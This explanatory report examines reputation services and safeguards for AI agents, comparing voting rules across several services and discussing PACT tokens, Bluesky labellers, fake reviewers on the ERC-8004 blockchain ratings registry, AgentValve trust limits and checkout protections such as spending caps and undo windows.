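Agent developers can credibly threaten to drop a reputation service only if their agents have something else to rely on. If an agent consults three services and its developer drops one, the agent loses only some of its warnings. Using several services can also keep one operator's mistake, or a court order against that operator, from determining what the agent can reach, depending on how the developer combines the services' verdicts.

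### Combining three verdicts

Suppose three services each wrongly flag 2% of harmless pages and catch 80% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. If the agent blocks any page that at least one service flags, it blocks 5.9% of harmless pages (1 − 0.98³). If it requires at least two flags, it blocks only 0.12% (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³).

Stricter rules also let more harmful pages through. For a million pages, of which 1,000 are harmful, the results are:

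| Rule for blocking | Harmless pages blocked, of 999,000 | Harmful pages caught, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One service, used alone | 19,980 (2%) | 800 |
| Any of the three flags the page | 58,749 (5.9%) | 992 |
| At least two flag it | 1,183 (0.12%) | 896 |
| All three flag it | 8 (0.0008%) | 512 |
| Any of these rules, if the services copy one another | 19,980 (2%) | 800 |

Requiring two flags instead of one spares about 57,600 harmless pages and lets through 96 more harmful ones, or one for every 600 spared. Blocking on any flag is worthwhile only if a harmful page costs more than 600 times as much as a wrongly blocked one. If a harmful page does $5 of damage and a wrong block costs the user two cents, the ratio is 250, so the agent should wait for two flags. For skills, if one in 100 is malicious, blocking on any flag refuses about 59 more harmless skills for each additional malicious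 one it stops. If a malicious skill does $2,000 of damage and refusing a harmless one costs $10, the 59 refusals cost $590, so the agent should block on any flag.

If the services copy one another, the developer pays for three but gets no more accuracy than one would provide. Real services probably fall somewhere between copying and full independence, because even separately built scanners tend to make correlated errors. Suppose the three always reach the same verdict on a third of pages and judge the rest independently. The two-flag rule is then still clearly better than one service. It catches 86% of harmful pages and blocks about 0.75% of harmless ones, six times as many as with full independence.

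The two-flag rule works badly when most of the services miss most threats. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers found that ClawHub's AI scanner caught 61% of problems, VirusTotal 25% and the static analyser 22%. If their errors were independent, requiring two flags would catch only 27% of problems, less than half of what the AI scanner caught alone. The rule would also cut wrong flags from 19% to 4%. A developer with one good service and two poor ones should give the good one more weight, or use each only for the kind of item it judges well.

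The rule also determines who has power over the ink shop. If one flag is enough, Alder, Birch and Cedar can each block the shop alone, so a record company or government can approach whichever operator is least likely to resist. The shop's owner also has to watch three lists instead of one. If the agent needs two flags, anyone who wants the shop blocked has to get two operators to flag it.

Under the two-flag rule, using three services would cost about twice as much as using one, because the agent needs the third verdict only when the first two disagree, which happens for about 4% of harmless pages. At one cent a lookup, checking a million pages would cost about $20,400, compared with $30,000 if the agent checked every page with all three. The agent also reveals its user's browsing to at least two companies, unless the services use downloaded lists or relays.

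### Lists that anyone can publish

Developers and websites can combine services more easily if the services share a format. Cloudflare's registry format, proposed during the dispute over signed agents, is a plain text file of web addresses, each leading to an agent's public keys. A university could publish a list of research agents on an ordinary website or email it. Cloudflare offers its own list in the same format for use on other companies' servers.

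Each entry can come with a card that gives the agent's name, purpose, contact address and expected request rate. Cloudflare developed the format partly because Amazon wanted each customer of its agent platform to sign requests separately. A website could then block one badly behaved customer without blocking the others. But developers write their own cards, so a list's reliability depends on how well its publisher checks them.

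Several lists have the opposite effect when they admit agents instead of blocking them. If a site accepts agents on any of three lists, the piano tuners' ordering agent needs only one publisher to approve it. But a fraudster also needs only one, and will look for the most careless publisher. Requiring agents to be on two lists would keep out more fraudsters but also more newcomers.

#### PACT

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a planned standard it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. PACT would let visitors show websites that they are unlikely to be abusive without revealing who they are. The design limits how much each visitor can do instead of trying to establish whether the visitor is human (Mozilla, 2026).

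Such a limit works only if an attacker can't cheaply become thousands of visitors. PACT therefore ties it to something scarce, such as a paid subscription or an established account:

1. A business that already knows the user, called an Anchor, gives the user's browser some anonymous tokens. A VPN company could do this for its subscribers.
2. The browser presents a token to a Moderator, which sets the limits for a website. The website can be its own Moderator or share one with other sites.
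3. The Moderator confirms that the token came from an Anchor it trusts, without learning which one, and issues a credential with a starting allowance.
4. As the user browses, the Moderator raises or lowers the allowance according to the visitor's behaviour. It can't link the visits to one another.

An AI agent could carry its user's credentials, which would make the user answerable for its behaviour. Alternatively, the company that runs the agent could become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents. If a site allowed 100 requests an hour per credential, an attacker who wanted to make a million requests an hour would need 10,000 credentials. If each credential required a $5 subscription, that would cost $50,000.

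Each site chooses its Moderator and each Moderator chooses its Anchors, so no single company has to approve every agent. Mozilla still sees two ways gatekeepers could return. A Moderator that covers many sites can reduce a visitor's access to all of them at once. And because a Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for an abusive visitor, it may accept only large, familiar companies as Anchors. To address this, Mozilla proposes combining encrypted reports from many visits into a score for each Anchor, without revealing any individual visitor's Anchor.

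Visitors without tokens could also lose access gradually, even if nobody sets out to exclude them. Suppose a site gets 900 honest visitors and 100 abusive ones, and none of the abusive ones has a token. When 10% of honest visitors have tokens, abusive visitors make up 11% of those without. When 95% have tokens, the share rises to 69%, although the number of abusive visitors hasn't changed. A site owner would have good reason to turn away everyone without a token, including the 45 honest visitors.

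PACT is still largely a plan. It was not available at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). Mozilla says many details still need work and the whole system needs a rigorous security analysis.

#### Bluesky's labelling services

On the social network Bluesky, anyone can run a service that attaches labels such as "rude" or "threat" to posts, and users choose which services to subscribe to, according to *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026). Each user's settings determine what happens to a labelled post. An agent could work the same way, with one service supplying the label "suspicious" and the user deciding whether that label triggers a warning or a block.

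Bluesky's own labelling service applies to every account by default, while users have to find and subscribe to the others. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) points out that this can limit the reach of independent services. The same would probably happen with reputation services for agents. If ten services were available but 90% of developers kept the default and the rest split evenly among the other nine, the market would be about as concentrated as one with 1.2 services of equal size.

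Choice is still useful in such a market, because developers can leave quickly if the default service starts blocking harmless shops. But they have to notice the problem first. A setup screen could help by asking each developer to pick from a few tested services, with none preselected. Some would pick badly, so the screen should show error rates for the kind of item the agent will check.

Bluesky also runs separate services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with those countries' laws. Each country's service applies by default to people connecting from there, and the ones for Germany, Turkey and Brazil have issued labels. So user choice hasn't freed Bluesky from government demands. But because the services are separate, one country's rules don't apply to everyone, whereas DNS4EU applied French blocks worldwide.

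### Open ledgers and fake reviewers

A shared public record could go further by removing the operator. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement so that none of them can alter or delete entries alone. It has been in use on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026. The standard defines three registries:

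- The Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number and links it to a file describing its services.
- The Reputation Registry lets anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators post a rating. Reviewers can withdraw their ratings but not erase them.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating a calculation.

No company can quietly remove an agent from this record or rewrite its history. But nobody checks who is posting, so the record is open to a Sybil attack, where one party pretends to be many, like a restaurant owner who writes 50 reviews under 50 names. Any system that counts opinions is vulnerable if new identities are easy to create, and software can create thousands of them in minutes.

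Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and rating recorded on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The Validation Registry was not yet in use on any of them. To find fake reviewers, the researchers traced the first money that each reviewer's account received and flagged groups whose funding led back to the same source:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
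|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

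Across the three blockchains, about 82% of rated agents had no valid feedback left after the researchers removed the flagged reviewers. Shared funding doesn't prove that reviewers are fake, since strangers may have received their first money from the same exchange. But the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores with the same wording, which looks automated. The owners of the rated agents may be innocent, because a group can rate an agent without its owner's involvement.

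Other evidence suggests that the ratings are unreliable. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them came without proof of a payment or a completed task. Reviewers also used incompatible scales. Under the tag "review", some rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 5 could be excellent or terrible.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the registry permits scores so large that one rating can move the average to any value. If an ink seller has nine ratings averaging 90, a tenth rating of −810 reduces its average to zero. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 helps only a little. A seller with ten ratings averaging 80 can reach 90 by adding ten fake ratings of 100, which would cost less than three cents on Base. Using the median instead of the average would protect against a single extreme score but not against many fake reviewers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings,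 and at Base's median price an attacker could outnumber those ratings for about $4.20.

The plain average in ERC-8004 is not intended as a measure of trust. ERC-8004 warns about Sybil attacks and requires anyone who requests a summary to specify whose ratings to include. The design relies on outside services to work out which reviewers should count. Some services already produce their own scores, and if most agents used the same service, its operator would have much the same power as Alder. The ledger would still help, because a competitor could start from the same public data.

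Xiong and colleagues recommend linking each rating to a real transaction, limiting the influence of each funding source, and making it more expensive to influence scores that control more money. Proof of payment would be weak by itself, since a fraudster can pay himself through fake customers.

Even honest ratings can mislead if one score covers different kinds of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of choosing an agent to check the security of software that handles $10 million. One candidate has fixed bugs in 500 programs, with a 92% success rate according to automated tests. The other has done 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. A single score would probably favour the first, although the second has the relevant experience. The paper proposes separate records for each type of task, which would also show how thoroughly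 the work was checked. The researchers have not yet built the system.

It is also unclear how much agents use these ledgers. On Base, the median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received only $0.70. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that transactions through x402, a payment system often used with ERC-8004, had fallen considerably, and that incentives may have inflated the early numbers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) concludes that supporters still need to show with figures that such systems work better for agents' payments than centralised ones.

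### AgentValve limits the money at risk

A fraudster with 10,000 fake identities does less damage if honest agents can lose only a fixed amount to all of them combined. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system with such a limit. Each agent extends a certain amount of trust, measured in money, to agents it has dealt with. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust connects the buyer to the seller, with enough unused capacity at every link.

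Suppose honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to members of a fraudulent group. The fraudsters can create thousands of identities and declare unlimited trust in one another, but every payment from an honest agent to the group has to cross one of the links that make up that $20. Each payment reserves part of the $20, so other payments can't use that part at the same time. If the buyer is satisfied, the reserved amount becomes available again and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows. If the buyer reports a bad result, the reserved amount disappears.

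In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, AgentValve kept the money at risk at the original limit. Two simpler policies, which let agents spend more with sellers that had more positive ratings or a higher volume of reported sales, put up to 10,000 times as much at risk. AgentValve limits the total a fraudster can take, which a spending cap on each agent can't do.

With this protection, approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is a lot to add to a $1 purchase. The system also refuses many honest payments when few agents are connected to one another. In a network of 1,055 agents reconstructed from Ethereum transactions, it approved only half of the test payments even with the most generous settings. With similar settings, it approved nearly all test payments in a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents.

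AgentValve also needs a starting set of trusted agents, called TrustRoots, which the design assumes are honest. New sellers can buy a limited amount of trust from them for a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust they buy. Someone has to choose the TrustRoots, so the system reduces central power but doesn't eliminate it.

The limit also applies only to the money at risk at one time. If buyers don't report a fraud before the deadline, the capacity returns and the fraudster can use it again. A fraudster who took $20 a week this way would take $1,040 a year. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest different deadlines for different services. A fraudster could also serve customers honestly for months to earn more trust before cheating them.

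### Safeguards that work without a reputation

Some precautions limit the damage an agent can do, regardless of its reputation. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) recommends four for businesses and public services that deal with agents: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the action. He also recommends checking an agent's identity and permission when it provides them. But he advises businesses to protect important actions even when they can't tell whether the user or an agent is performing them.

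At checkout, a retailer could compare an agent's order with a signed record of what the user had allowed, as Fortune (2026) describes. If the user had asked the agent only to compare ink prices, the retailer would refuse the order. The user would get a plain explanation of what the agent had tried to do and why the retailer had stopped it. This would protect the user even if every reputation service had rated the agent trustworthy.

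The same precautions make a wrong verdict less damaging. If users can cancel an ink order for 24 hours, an agent can try an unfamiliar shop without requiring the shop to have a perfect record. In the earlier example, one service could stop 18% of agents' page visits when agents looked up 40% of pages. If better safeguards let agents look up only 10% of pages, the same service could stop 4.5% of visits.

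These measures cause delays and cost money. A shop that waits 24 hours before sending ink will lose customers who need it today, and some honest sellers will receive their money later. Loosemore finds early evidence from payment systems encouraging, but doesn't yet know whether the same approach will suit benefits, health or housing services.

Companies may also set these safeguards to suit themselves. Chan warns that default spending limits could be too high and that companies could hide the undo function for some actions. He compares this with credit cards, where regulation made it easier for customers to dispute fraudulent charges.

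### A public or non-profit service

Another possibility is a service that doesn't have to make a profit. Chan gives reasons why private companies might provide a poor service. Besides the favouritism already mentioned, they may spend too little on security or prevent an agent from taking its reputation to a competitor. Customers also seldom choose a product because it reduces risks to everyone else, so companies have little reason to pay for protection against failures that spread across the whole market.

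He doesn't think these concerns justify a public service yet. Government help is clearly necessary only when agents need to prove someone's official identity, because governments hold the records. For other services, he recommends that consumer and security agencies test private systems. If they find serious failures, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate them, or set up trusted institutions to provide the service.

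The main objection to a state-run service is that it would give the state control over what agents can reach. A government could add opposition websites to the list or monitor which pages people's agents look up. Russia's root certificate already raises the same concern. Chan notes that fear of surveillance or censorship might stop people from using such a service, and that governments may lack the skills to build it.

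A non-profit would be further from government but might not be strong enough to resist it. Quad9 had no shareholders to satisfy, yet it struggled with the cost of fighting blocking orders. A public grant for legal defence could help if the government couldn't withdraw the money when it disliked a case.

A public service would be less dangerous as one of several. If agents blocked a website only when at least two of three services flagged it, a government that controlled one service could not block a site through that service alone. The government could still order the other operators to flag the site, but they could challenge the order in court. The public service could also publish its test data, which would help smaller competitors improve.

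### What suits each kind of user

A small developer will usually do best with one well-tested service and strong safeguards. Three paid services would mean extra contracts, software and fees, while a spending cap and a confirmation step before unusual purchases are fairly cheap to build. The developer should use a common format where one exists and keep the service's name in a setting users can change, so replacing the service doesn't require rewriting the agent. For installing code, where one mistake can do serious damage, a second service is probably worth paying for.

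A large platform can afford several services and should test whether their errors are independent. It can require two flags before blocking an ordinary page, but stop and examine a skill if any service flags it. It also has enough traffic to measure how accurate each service is for different kinds of item and weight the verdicts accordingly. If it runs its own reputation service, it should let other developers' agents use competing ones, though its choice of default service will matter more than the number of options it offers.

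A regulator should encourage common formats, neutral choices and safeguards at the point of use. It should also ask large developers how much of their agents' activity each service could stop alone, since ten services provide little protection if one can overrule the rest. But dividing the power will make the regulator's own orders harder to enforce. If most agents block a tool only when two services flag it, ordering one operator to block a dangerous tool will have little effect. For real emergencies, the regulator could publish a short list, with the legal basis for each entry, and require developers to obey it. A court should be able to review each entry, and each should expire unless the regulator renews it.
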